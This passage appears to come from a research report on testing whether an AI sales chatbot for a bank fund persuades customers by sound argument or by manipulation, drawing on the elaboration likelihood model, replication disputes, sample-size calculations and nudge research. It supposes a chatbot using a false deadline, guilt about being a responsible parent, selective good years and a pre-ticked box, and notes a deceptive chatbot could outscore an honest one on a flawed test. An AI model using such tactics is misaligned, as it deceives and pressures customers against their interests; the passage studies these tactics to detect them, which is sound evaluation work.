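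This index measures the direction of people's thoughts but not how much they thought. A customer whose only thought was "sounds good" would score 1, the maximum. To detect manipulation, an evaluator would do better to record what each thought is about. "The charge is lower than I pay now" is about the merits of the fund, but "I'd better hurry" is not. Someone who writes "too expensive, but I'd feel bad saying no" has probably thought about the merits and then yielded to guilt, which the ratings alone could not show.

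However, such lists may be poor records of what happened. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce their responses. When asked to explain a response, people tend to give whatever cause seems plausible. A customer might cite the fund's charges because a sensible investor would consider them. Thought-listing partly avoids this problem because it asks for thoughts rather than causes, but it still relies on memory. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) compared people's later accounts of their thinking on four tasks and found substantial forgetting or fabrication in every one.

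Having people think aloud during the task relies less on their memory, but it can change how they think. In the same experiments, it changed how accurately people did simple addition and chose between two gambles. A customer who has to explain each reaction to the chatbot may start to examine claims they would otherwise not have noticed.

Some researchers use rating scales instead. In *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I was looking for flaws in the message". Ratings are quicker to score than a list of thoughts, but they still depend on people knowing how they processed the message and reporting it honestly.

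Listed thoughts can also agree with people's attitudes without having caused them. In an experiment by Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues, students' thoughts about an exam correlated with their attitudes to it at 0.59, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but the quality of the arguments affected neither. The students may have already disliked exams and listed thoughts that fit that attitude.

### Reading the route from people's comments

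Inferring how people think from what they write of their own accord, without running an experiment, can go wrong. The bank could do this at little cost by having a language model sort the thousands of customer replies to its chatbot that it already has into central and peripheral. *Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model*, a 2025 study of rumours spread with AI-generated images and videos, illustrates the risk. Two people coded 11,942 comments from Chinese platforms. They counted reasons, questions about sources and wider reflection as signs of the central route, and emotional expression, appeals to authority or the majority, personal attacks and simple agreement as signs of the peripheral route. By this method, 90.5 per cent of the comments were peripheral, and three quarters of those were emotional.

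Many of the emotional comments demanded that the authorities punish whoever had made the rumours. Their writers had evidently concluded that the rumours were false, so the rumours had not persuaded them by either route. They may have reached that conclusion by studying the video closely, reading a correction or guessing, and their anger is consistent with any of these.

One rumour claimed that China's Hanging Monastery had collapsed. The study gives "Scared me to death, AI fakes are terrifying" as an example of a peripheral comment. It also quotes a central comment in which the writer mentions having visited the monastery that morning, then uses the same words. The study could therefore classify two people with the same evidence and reaction differently because one mentioned the visit.

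The coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1). This shows that they applied the scheme consistently, but not that the scheme identifies how people think. The study acknowledges that people who post comments may be unusually emotional, and that its method cannot measure psychological processes directly. Similarly, if a customer replied to the chatbot with "Great, I'm in!", an evaluator could not tell from the reply how long she had thought about the decision.

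### What makes an argument strong

The experiment avoids this guesswork, but its first step, the pretest, has a weakness. It defines strong arguments by their effect on people who think about them. O'Keefe points out that Petty and Cacioppo acknowledged that they had "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious".

In a 1990 book quoted by van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues, O'Keefe argued that the central finding, that attentive people are persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones, is circular. Strong arguments are defined as the ones that persuade people who think, so reporting the finding is like reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". If attentive people found the strong arguments no more persuasive, researchers would conclude that they had chosen the wrong arguments or had failed to make people think, rather than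 that the theory was wrong.

The objection applies fully only to people who think carefully about the arguments. The definition implies that they will show a gap between strong and weak arguments, but it doesn't imply whether people distracted by counting tones will show the same gap. Researchers had to discover that distraction shrinks it, and a separate check on the distraction makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Areni, a marketing researcher, similarly argues that the pretest definition has helped identify when persuasion depends on people's scrutiny of the information, but has been less useful for working out how to construct a compelling argument.

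The circularity is a much bigger problem if an evaluator treats a high score as proof that the chatbot gave people good reasons. Suppose the pretest includes the argument from the previous section that cites only the fund's three good years. People who don't know about the bad years will probably react favourably, so the argument will be classed as strong. Attentive customers will then be more impressed by it than distracted ones, which will make the interaction large. A chatbot that excelled at deceiving careful people could therefore score higher than an honest one.

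The pretest result also depends on who takes part. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments in which Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann asked Americans to rate arguments about political claims. People gave higher ratings to arguments with better evidence, but in the first experiment, their existing agreement with the claim affected ratings about three times as much as the quality of the evidence did.

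In the third experiment, some of the arguments contained evidence on both sides. The researchers used essentially the same sentences for opposite conclusions, changing only the order and the ending. Left-leaning participants preferred the left-leaning version, and right-leaning participants preferred the right-leaning one. Similarly, if an evaluator pretests arguments on enthusiastic investors, the arguments they rate as strong might not persuade ordinary savers. Pretest participants should therefore resemble the customers in the main experiment, including in their existing opinions of such funds.

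### Probability and desirability

The pretest also combines two qualities that people may not be equally able to judge. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) distinguish an argument's strength from its valence. Strength, in this narrower sense, is how probable the argument makes a consequence of the proposal, and valence is how desirable that consequence would be. If the bank's chatbot claims that the fund will beat a savings account, the claim's strength depends on the evidence for it, and its valence depends on how much the customer wants a higher return.

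Areni and Lutz had people judge Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments and found that the "strong" and "weak" sets differed in valence but not in strength. The strong arguments described consequences that students wanted, such as higher starting salaries, and the weak ones described consequences they cared less about or didn't want. So students who preferred the strong set may just have noticed which consequences they would like, without assessing any evidence.

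*The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) finds the same problem in other studies. Some of the weak arguments in those studies mentioned consequences that were irrelevant to the participants, and others mentioned undesirable ones, so they were in effect arguments against the proposal. If a weak argument for the savings fund were that it locks customers' money away for ten years, almost anyone who read it would like the fund less. The resulting gap would show that customers had read the argument, but not that they could tell sound evidence from unsound.

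O'Keefe's remedy is to judge the arguments by standards that don't depend on whether they persuade. Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues did this for 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments. Two judges identified the type of reasoning in each argument and answered critical questions for that type. For an argument that attributes a rise in grades to students working harder, one question is whether anything else could plausibly explain the rise. The answers counted against the strong arguments about 3 per cent of the time and against the weak ones about 25 per cent of the time. The strong arguments were better, as O'Keefe had suspected. The weak ones had flaws in their evidence as well as in the consequences they promised, which suggests that Areni and Lutz's participants had overlooked the flaws in the evidence.

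The researchers then tested whether readers notice such flaws when they have a reason to look. They gave 60 students at the University of Nijmegen in the Netherlands a message in favour of a new oral exam. Half read that their own university would introduce the exam the following year, and the other half that the University of Leiden would introduce it in about ten years. Every version promised higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries, so valence stayed the same. The weak versions gave flawed evidence for these promises. The university where grades had risen had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials, a teacher vouched for the better teaching, and the salary evidence came from a single hotel and catering school.

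The flaws made no detectable difference to attitudes, even among students who expected to take the exam. Only two of the 302 favourable or unfavourable thoughts the students listed mentioned any of the flaws. With 15 readers per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on attitudes, but the lack of thoughts about the flaws is still informative because the flaws were not subtle.

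In a later experiment that varied both qualities, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken (2006), in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, found that arguments were more persuasive when they described more desirable consequences, but not when they had better evidence. Neither result depended on how involved the readers were. This does not fit well with the theory, which predicts that quality should matter more to involved readers. Perhaps judging whether a consequence is desirable takes so little thought that even uninvolved readers can do it.

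According to *The impact of argument strength in health communication*, arguments that better meet independent standards convince people more, but the differences are fairly small and appear only when the audience is paying attention. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues interviewed people without special training about why one argument was stronger than another, and the interviewees drew on general criteria from informal logic. But they could compare the arguments, whereas a bank customer sees only one version of the case for the fund.

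### Building better sets of arguments

These results suggest using two kinds of argument pairs. In one, the evidence is equally good but the consequences differ in value. For example, customers might learn that they can withdraw their money within a day, or that they can choose the colour of their bank card. In the other, the promised consequence is the same but the evidence differs. For example, an independent auditor might report that a fund has gained an average of 5 per cent a year over the past ten years, or the fund's sales manager might make the same claim without showing any figures.

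The first kind can show whether customers thought about what the fund would do for them, and the second whether they considered how well the chatbot supported its claims. If attentive customers distinguish only the first kind, they have elaborated to some extent but remain easy to mislead. That evidence wouldn't justify counting the chatbot's success as rational persuasion.

Experts can prepare the pairs without a complete theory of good argument because, as O'Keefe notes, people can often agree that one argument is better than another while disagreeing about the general principles. Two or more judges could rate the arguments independently, without knowing which are meant to be strong. Hoffmann and Catrambone take the more modest approach of identifying objectively bad arguments. They extend the familiar requirements that reasons be acceptable, relevant and sufficient into eight criteria,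 with instructions for applying them.

For the bank, these judges should include someone who knows about investments and has the fund's complete record. The judges would reject the argument based on three selected years, or move it to a separately tested set of misleading arguments, however well it did in the pretest. The evaluator can still use the pretest to find out whether customers understand the arguments and care about the consequences.

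### Letting a chatbot make the case

Traditional experiments give everyone in a group the same text, but a chatbot writes new arguments in each conversation. If one customer asks about charges and another about inflation, they will get different arguments for the fund. An evaluator who only told the chatbot to "argue well" or "argue badly" could not be sure what had changed, because the chatbot told to argue badly might also be ruder or briefer, or contradict itself.

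One solution is to limit the chatbot to a bank of arguments that judges and pretest participants have already rated. The evaluator could let the chatbot talk freely with volunteers and collect the arguments it uses. From these, the evaluator would prepare a strong set and a weak set, matched on topic and similar in length, and randomly assign the chatbot one set for each conversation. The chatbot could reorder and rephrase the arguments to fit the customer's questions, but could not add reasons or facts.

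Language models do not always follow such instructions. A chatbot limited to the sales manager's claim about returns might add that the fund holds a wide range of shares, which would strengthen a weak argument. Someone therefore has to check the transcripts for additions and omissions. The evaluator should report how often the chatbot broke the rules, but still analyse all customers according to the set they were randomly assigned. The chatbot probably strays most when customers ask searching questions, so excluding those customers would make the groups no longer comparable.

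Distraction may not reduce how much customers think about a chatbot's replies, because they can read more slowly. Someone who is counting tones might take twice as long and think as much as anyone else. The evaluator could prevent this by showing each reply for a fixed time. Limiting the length of the whole conversation would work less well, because hurried customers would also see fewer arguments. Varying personal relevance instead avoids both problems. For example, the evaluator could tell some participants that they will soon choose between the fund and a savings account with real money, and tell others that the fund is open only to customers abroad. Since half the participants receive weak arguments, the evaluator should use an invented fund and tell participants so before they make any decision about their own savings.

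With this control, the evaluator no longer tests quite the chatbot that the bank would release. Much of a chatbot's influence may come from choosing the argument that suits a particular person, or from inventing one on the spot. A fixed set of arguments limits what the chatbot can choose from and prevents it from inventing new ones. A customer may also ask what happened to the fund in a year that the set doesn't cover. The chatbot then has to avoid the question, which may put the customer off more than any weak argument would. Typing questions and answers may itself make people think more than reading an advertisement would, so findings from older experiments with printed messages may not apply to chatbots.

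An evaluator could instead let the chatbot argue freely and have judges rate its arguments afterwards. This keeps the conversation realistic but gives up random assignment of the arguments. Customers who ask good questions may receive better arguments and may also be more cautious about investing, so a comparison based on the ratings would mix the effect of the arguments with the effect of the customers' caution.

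As a compromise, researchers could record free conversations, replace the chatbot's strong arguments with weak ones in half the copies, and show the transcripts to new participants. The wording and tactics would then be the chatbot's own, and researchers could again randomly assign participants to strong or weak arguments. But participants would be reading answers to somebody else's questions, and a remark about responsible parents may have little force for a reader who knows it was meant for another person.

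## Checking whether the theory and its findings hold up

A low argument-quality interaction counts against the bank's chatbot only if honest messages reliably produce a higher one. An evaluator can't assume they do, because many findings in psychology have shrunk or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half held up, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones.

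### The dispute over need for cognition

Researchers have tested and debated the need for cognition version of the persuasion experiment several times. In the original 1983 study, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris asked students who scored in the top or bottom third on need for cognition to rate how compelling they found the arguments for a comprehensive exam. The interaction between need for cognition and argument quality explained 17 per cent of the variation in ratings that the experiment's other factors did not explain, which is a lot for an interaction.

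Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, ran a similar test with 2,365 students at 20 institutions in the United States and Canada. The finding was one of ten they examined, mainly to learn whether results change over a semester. Students again found the strong arguments more compelling, but those who enjoyed thinking showed no greater preference for them than other students. The interaction between argument strength and enjoyment of thinking explained about 0.005 per cent of the remaining variation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0 to 0.2 per cent. The interaction was not statistically significant at any of the 20 sites.

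Ebersole and colleagues considered several explanations for the missing interaction. One was that, to save time, they had measured need for cognition with only six questions. The answers had a reliability of 0.67, where 1 would mean no random error, compared with 0.87 for the original 34 questions. A less reliable questionnaire mixes up keen and reluctant thinkers, which makes differences between them harder to detect. But by the standard formula, this loss of reliability should reduce the variation explained only from 17 per cent to 13. Comparing just the top and bottom thirds of scorers, as in the 1983 study, didn't produce the interaction either.

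A more serious possibility is that the strong and weak arguments no longer differed enough. In 1983 the difference between them explained 59 per cent of the remaining variation in ratings, but in 2016 it explained only 3.3 per cent. If readers can barely tell two sets of arguments apart, thinking carefully will do little to make them respond differently to each. But Ebersole and colleagues found that sites with a larger difference between strong and weak arguments tended, if anything, to have a smaller interaction. With only 20 sites, that pattern could be due to chance.

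*Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence* (Wegener and Fabrigar, 2018) argues that researchers who repeat an experiment should test rival explanations of their results, as they would for a new finding. Wegener and Fabrigar are especially concerned that measures may work differently in the new study. The exam arguments, or any other published set, may also work differently, so an evaluator who borrows them should pretest them again.

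Petty and Cacioppo replied to *Many Labs 3* in 2016 with a commentary headed "Methodological choices have predictable consequences" that pointed to possible limitations of its procedure. Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of these and reported in 2017 that a revised procedure produced the interaction, while the *Many Labs 3* procedure did not. This seemed to vindicate the theory, although Petty, one of its founders, had helped to run the test.

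The *Many Labs* researchers Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment of Luttrell and colleagues at nine sites with 1,219 participants, in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*. With the revised procedure they did find the interaction, but it was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had reported (f² = 0.025, 95 per cent interval 0.006 to 0.056). f² is the share of the variation that the interaction explains, divided by the share that the whole statistical model leaves unexplained. For example, if a model explained 20 per cent of the variation in customers' ratings, and the interaction accounted for 2 of those 20 percentage points, f² would be 0.02 ÷ 0.80 = 0.025.

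When the researchers compared the two procedures directly, the revised one did not perform reliably better. If the procedures were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as theirs about 13.5 per cent of the time. This leaves open whether Petty and Cacioppo were right about the procedure, because detecting a difference between two small interactions takes many participants. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend using the revised procedure with large samples in future work.

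Replication databases may give only part of this history of the 1983 study. FORRT's entry, *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, lists *Many Labs 3* as the only replication and gives its outcome as "mixed".

### The wider record

Need for cognition is only one way to compare people who think more with people who think less. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* summarises a 2015 meta-analysis in which Carpenter pooled 134 effects from experiments that varied both argument quality and how people processed the message. Strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people used the central route, as the theory predicts. This is better evidence than any one experiment could provide, and makes it unlikely that the result comes only from Petty and Cacioppo's own materials.

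The interaction was weaker, however, in experiments that measured attitudes both before and after the message. This complicates AI evaluations, which commonly use that design, as in the invented test where customers rate the fund before and after they talk to the chatbot. People who have just stated an opinion may feel committed to it, or the first question may prompt everyone to think. An evaluator could ask for the first rating several days earlier, or ask only afterwards and rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable. Without the first rating, though, it is harder to separate the chatbot's influence from the opinions customers already held.

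Carpenter also found that ratings of how strongly the experimenters had manipulated their conditions did not reliably predict the size of the interaction effect. A stronger distraction, or a larger difference between the strong and weak arguments, should produce a larger interaction. Either the ratings were poor or researchers don't fully understand what makes the experiment work.

A meta-analysis can also overstate an effect if experiments with disappointing results are never published. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* examined all the claims in 200 papers and estimated that about 90 per cent were statistically significant. Researchers are unlikely to be right that often, so many failed experiments probably go unpublished. The average effect in published experiments is therefore an optimistic basis for planning a new one.

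Some recent experiments have failed to find the interaction between argument strength and people's ability or motivation to think about a message. In *The danger of not being typical*, a 2025 study, people judged a bank from webpages that had a strong or weak message and a typical or unusual look. Some of them also did a working-memory task. Strong messages raised the bank's rating as an employer by 0.64 points, but the memory task did not significantly change the advantage of strong messages over weak ones. A pattern that also depended on the look of the page just reached significance for one of the two outcomes. The memory task may not have been distracting enough. Hustinx and colleagues likewise found that people's involvement made no difference to the effect of argument strength.

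These results suggest that the interaction is real but small and easy to miss. Its absence in one modest study therefore isn't good evidence that a chatbot has bypassed people's reasoning.

### How many people an evaluator needs

The chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is its power. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent. They also usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. With those two conventions, the number of participants needed to detect an interaction is roughly

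N = 7.85 ÷ f²

The constant comes from the random error in any estimate. The typical size of that error is called the standard error. An estimate passes the 5 per cent test if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For estimates to pass 80 per cent of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or about 2.80 in total. The true effect's distance from zero, in standard errors, is approximately the square root of N × f², so squaring the unrounded value of 2.80 gives N × f² = 7.85.

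The 1983 and 2016 studies of need for cognition imply very different sample sizes. Their results can be compared on the same scale by using the ratio of explained to unexplained variation, so 17 per cent explained becomes 0.17 ÷ 0.83 = 0.205.

| Assumed size of the interaction | f² | People for 80% power | People for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 experiment | 0.205 | 38 | 51 |
| 2017 replication, top of the interval | 0.056 | 140 | 188 |
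| 2017 replication, best estimate | 0.025 | 314 | 420 |
| 2017 replication, bottom of the interval | 0.006 | 1,308 | 1,751 |
| *Many Labs 3*, top of the interval | 0.002 | 3,925 | 5,254 |

An evaluator who based the sample size on the best estimate would recruit 314 people. If the true value were at the bottom of the interval, the study would have a power of only about 28 per cent, so it would probably find no significant interaction even for a chatbot that explained the fund patiently and honestly. If the evaluator took a low interaction as a sign of manipulation, they would wrongly conclude that the chatbot was manipulative. Recruiting about 1,300 people would be safer.

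*Many Labs 3* tested 2,365 students, which by the same calculation gave it about a 96 per cent chance of detecting an interaction as small as 0.006. Its null result is therefore hard to attribute to too few participants. Something about the procedure may have weakened the interaction, as Petty and Cacioppo believed, or the true effect may be smaller than the 2017 replication suggested.

These figures describe need for cognition, which researchers measure but can't assign to people. Distracting people with a demanding task, or giving them a real choice about their own money, might separate careful from careless readers more sharply and produce a larger interaction. The bank could check this in a pilot study, though a small pilot would give only a very rough estimate.

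In the invented test of the two chatbots, the plain one had an interaction of 10 rating points. Suppose ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20, meaning that customers typically differ from their group's average by about that much. Detecting the 10-point interaction with 80 per cent power would take about 500 customers, whereas detecting a simple 10-point difference between two groups would take about 126. The interaction needs four times as many customers because it combines the random errors of four averages, each based on only a quarter of the customers.

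Comparing two chatbots requires even more customers. The evaluator would need about 1,240 for each chatbot, or nearly 2,500 altogether, to show that the pressing chatbot's interaction of 1 point is lower than the plain chatbot's 10. A test with a few hundred people could easily rank the chatbots in the wrong order.

Even a large study can't prove that an interaction is exactly zero. The evaluator should decide in advance what size would matter, say 5 points, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out an interaction that large. An interval from −2 to 4 would be good evidence that customers of the pressing chatbot gave the arguments little more weight when they could concentrate. An interval from −8 to 10 would leave the question open, although both are centred on 1.

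### Whether conversation makes people think more

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to consider an AI system's arguments more carefully by having them chat with it rather than just read. In May 2024 they ran two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, on immigration and on how schools handle controversial topics. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, argued against participants' existing views, or for one side or the other if they had no clear view.

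Some participants read a single generic message. Others read one that GPT-4 tailored to their background and politics (microtargeting). A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly for its position. A fourth group had a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique borrowed from counselling, in which the model asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

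Argyle and colleagues found that the treatments mostly moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and that neither tailoring nor conversation added much to the generic message. They had expected persuasion to increase with each treatment, from the generic message to the motivational interview, but the interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. The experiments were large enough to detect differences between treatments of about 1.5 to 2 points, so conversation is unlikely to have a big advantage in this setting.

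Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration and tailoring may need to be revised or even replaced, though they warn against reading too much into their results. That warning is well founded for the elaboration likelihood model. They intended conversation to increase elaboration, but none of the questions they describe asking afterwards measured how much people thought about the arguments. The questions covered people's policy views, confidence, voting intentions and respect for opponents, and how persuasive they found the experience.

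Conversation might even have reduced such thinking. Someone who has to compose six replies may focus on what to type next, while a reader can reread a difficult sentence. The exchanges also lasted a few minutes at most. The motivational interviewer had instructions not to introduce new arguments, so participants in that group had only their own to weigh.

More elaboration does not necessarily mean more persuasion. Petty and Cacioppo predict that it will increase the effect of strong arguments and reduce the effect of weak ones, since people who think about a weak argument notice its flaws. People may also use the extra thought to resist arguments against their own politics. If conversation made some participants more receptive and others more critical, average persuasion could stay the same.

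Argyle and colleagues could not separate these possibilities because they kept the content of the arguments similar across treatments. They had a model summarise each argument in one sentence to check for overlap. That was sensible for comparing ways of delivering a message, but it means nobody can calculate an argument-quality interaction from the results. They also measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't test whether views formed in conversation last longer.

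The bank's evaluator could test whether chatting increases elaboration by giving customers strong or weak arguments for the fund, either in a chat or on a page. If it does, the gap between strong and weak arguments should be wider in the chat. In a hypothetical example, strong arguments might beat weak ones by 12 points in the chat and by 7 on the page. Until someone has run such a test for a given chatbot, an evaluator shouldn't assume that customers who type long replies are on the central route.

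### One process or two

Even a reliable interaction wouldn't show that people have two separate ways of being persuaded. In 1999 Kruglanski and Thompson proposed the unimodel, which Simply Psychology describes as a single-process theory. On this account, people always reason from evidence to a conclusion by if-then rules. One customer reasons that if a fund charges little, she will keep more of her returns. Another applies the same kind of rule to different evidence, reasoning that if a famous investor backs a fund, it is probably sound.

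Kruglanski and Thompson argued that the early experiments had accidentally made arguments seem to work differently from cues such as the speaker's status. The arguments in those studies tended to be long and complicated, while the cues were short and simple, so the arguments influenced only people who were thinking hard. When the information about the speaker was also long, such as a résumé of several pages, it too influenced only people who were thinking hard. They also claimed that arguments and cues work the same way once they are equally relevant to the conclusion.

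The résumé result is less damaging to Petty and Cacioppo's theory than it may appear, because on their definition information about a speaker can be an argument. A tired patient may rely on the title "doctor", while one who is facing major surgery may study the surgeon's record in detail. The result is still a warning to evaluators, who tend to write a chatbot's arguments in several sentences and its cues in a few words. If distraction weakens the arguments but not the cue, the difference in length could be the whole explanation. The bank's evaluator could test this by adding a one-line argument ("The annual charge is 0.2 per cent") and a detailed account of the famous investor's career.

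Petty and Cacioppo's defence has invited a different complaint. They allow a single feature of a message to play several roles, so that a good mood, for example, can act as a cue when people are thinking little and colour their thoughts when they are thinking a lot. In one experiment that Simply Psychology describes, people in a good mood liked an advertised pen more at both levels of thinking. Those who thought little apparently liked it because they felt good, and those who thought more came up with more good things about it. Critics object that a researcher can explain almost any result by choosing the role afterwards. A First Look, a textbook's website, reports a related charge by Paul Mongeau and James Stiff, that nobody can adequately test or falsify the theory, particularly on what makes an argument strong. (The circular pretest definition is part of the trouble.)

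This criticism applies more to careless uses of the theory than to the theory itself. Some of its predictions are risky. For example, distraction should make strong arguments less persuasive but weak ones more so, because it interrupts people's objections. Petty, Wells and Brock reported this pattern in 1976, and few rival accounts predict that a distracted audience is sometimes easier to convince. But when a feature can play several roles, evaluators have to say beforehand which one they expect. If they expect the famous investor's name to act as a cue, they should write down that it will raise ratings among distracted customers, whatever the arguments, and have little effect on attentive ones. They also need a way to check how much customers thought without relying on the ratings.

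Psychologists have had a similar argument about dual-process theories of thinking in general. Melnikoff and Bargh objected in 2018 that these theories group features that don't reliably occur together, such as being unconscious, unintentional, effortless and hard to control. A skilled typist, for example, types intentionally but with little effort and hardly any awareness of individual keys. If features combine this freely, it would be a mistake to sort all thought into two types.

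Evans and Stanovich had already answered a version of this objection in 2013, since their definition of the two types leaves out speed and consciousness. They also pointed to evidence that time pressure and memory load change how people reason, and that Type 2 reasoning is related to general cognitive ability. Their answer is a reasonable defence of a narrower theory, but it does not justify treating anything quick, emotional or unnoticed as a product of the same system, which is common in work on AI persuasion.

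More recently, Wim De Neys has argued that current evidence can't show whether thinking involves one process or two, and that settling this would do little to explain how people think. He has also questioned the assumption that sound answers usually need slow thought. In some of the experiments, people answered a reasoning problem at once, often while holding something else in memory, and then answered again with time to reflect. Many who ended with the right answer had given it the first time. So a customer who dismisses the bank's deadline in half a second may be reasoning well.

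Evaluators can leave much of this dispute unresolved, because one process could produce an argument-quality interaction as easily as two. The dispute matters more for Kong's proposal to have a language model decide whether a reader will use System 1 or System 2. That proposal requires that people have two systems and that the model can tell from a comment which one they will use.

### Cut-offs

No experiment described here has found a cutoff score above which customers have taken the central route and below which they have not. Petty and Cacioppo always described elaboration as a continuum, and researchers divide it into "high" and "low" mainly because experiments with fewer conditions are easier to run.

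Cut-offs also discard information. The students in *Many Labs 3* had an average need-for-cognition score of 3.22 out of 5, so an evaluator who split similar people near the middle would put someone with 3.1 in the low group and someone with 3.3 in the high group, although the two barely differ. If the scores followed a bell curve, splitting them at the middle would lose about 36 per cent of the variation that the interaction could explain. The evaluator would then need about 490 people to get the statistical power that 314 would give with unsplit scores.

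Testing several levels of distraction would be more informative. Customers could hear no tones, a few tones or a rapid series, and the evaluator could see whether the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments narrows gradually or drops suddenly. A gradual decline would not rule out two processes, however. Customers might each switch abruptly from weighing the facts to following a cue, but at different levels of distraction, so the average gap would still narrow gradually.

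The bank may still need a pass mark, because it has to decide whether to release the chatbot. It could require, for instance, that the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments among attentive customers be at least three quarters as large as when the same arguments appear on a plain printed page. The evaluator would report the measured gaps and their confidence intervals along with the verdict. Persuasion research can help measure those gaps, but the bank or a regulator would set the three-quarters threshold, based on how much interference with customers' judgement it was willing to tolerate.

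## Testing influence with disclosure, warnings and forced reflection

An experiment with strong and weak arguments can require thousands of customers, and it works best when the chatbot keeps to a fixed set of arguments. Research on nudges suggests another test, which lets the chatbot talk freely. The evaluator tells some customers that the chatbot is trying to influence them, and how, or makes them stop and think before they decide. The influence should weaken if it works only while customers don't notice or examine it. To use this test, an evaluator doesn't have to accept that manipulation is hidden by definition, only that some tactics depend on concealment.

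### Nudges in the dark

*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) discusses two standard examples of nudges. In one, a school puts healthy food at the front of the cafeteria line, where students are more likely to take it. In the other, an employer asks staff to commit next year's pay rise to their pensions, because people find it easier to give up money they haven't yet received. Bovens wrote that the mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark". A student who learns why the salad comes first may walk past it, since being first in line is no reason to prefer a food.

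Bovens offered no experiments to support this, and one of his own examples complicates it. People who buy a new car often add an expensive radio they would never buy at that price the next day. When someone points this out, they try to be more consistent. Some refuse the radio, but others may conclude it would be worth buying the next day too. An evaluator therefore can't assume that everyone who learns about an influence will resist it.

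Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, thought Bovens had overstated the conflict between openness and effectiveness. They argued that all nudges affect automatic thinking, but only some go on to influence what people reflect on. They called a nudge transparent if its targets could reasonably be expected to work out its purpose and method. Combining these two distinctions gives four types, shown here with their examples and labels.

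| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| **Engages reflective thinking** | "Look right" painted on London streets ("transparent facilitation of consistent choice") | Clever wording of the risks of two medical treatments ("manipulation of choice") |
| **Works automatically** | Relaxing music as passengers board a plane ("transparent influence") | Registering people as organ donors unless they opt out ("non-transparent manipulation of behavior") |

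Transparency lets people resist a nudge whose aim they don't share if the nudge engages reflection, but it may not help if the nudge works automatically. For example, passengers can easily tell why an airline is playing soft music, but the music still relaxes them.

Some of the bank chatbot's tactics are hard to classify this way. The false deadline is a manipulation of choice, because customers reason from it without knowing that it is false. The ticked box on the sign-up form could count as transparent or non-transparent, because Hansen and Jespersen treat a new default setting on a printer as transparent but a new default for organ donation as non-transparent. The remark about responsible parents is harder to classify, because most customers would recognise it as an attempt to make them feel guilty but might feel guilty anyway. Hansen and Jespersen's scheme would probably class it as transparent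 influence, and a disclosure test would probably miss it, although several definitions of manipulation would cover it.

### The dispute over nudge effects

Disclosure can only weaken an influence that exists, and researchers disagree about how much nudges influence people. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. If customers' ratings of the fund had a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier invented example, an effect of 0.43 would raise the average rating by 8.6 points.

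Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that adjusts for disappointing results going unpublished. They estimated an overall effect of 0.04, less than one point on the bank's scale, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.14. For nudges in finance, the average effect fell from 0.23 to zero. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the overall estimate was 0.11.

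Mertens and colleagues' own adjustments put the average effect of nudges at 0.31 if publication bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, as Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. Szaszi and colleagues tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They were more concerned about the variation between studies. Under severe bias, 95 per cent of the effects would lie within about 1.00 of the average in either direction, so some nudges might work very well and others might backfire badly.

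Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) argued in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that such averages mean little, corrected or not. The largest effect among the food studies, 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served 50 per cent more pasta and people ate more. The smallest, −0.24, came from a study of an imaginary restaurant whose menu listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. Their average, 1.42, would not help anyone predict the effect of a new menu. Simmons and colleagues also found it implausible that every financial nudge has an effect of exactly zero.

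A 2026 reanalysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, explains why the corrected averages are so low. About 91 per cent of the published effects are positive, but the correction methods assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of the effects must be negative, and researchers must have left most of those unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few worked well and hardly any backfired, and the data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

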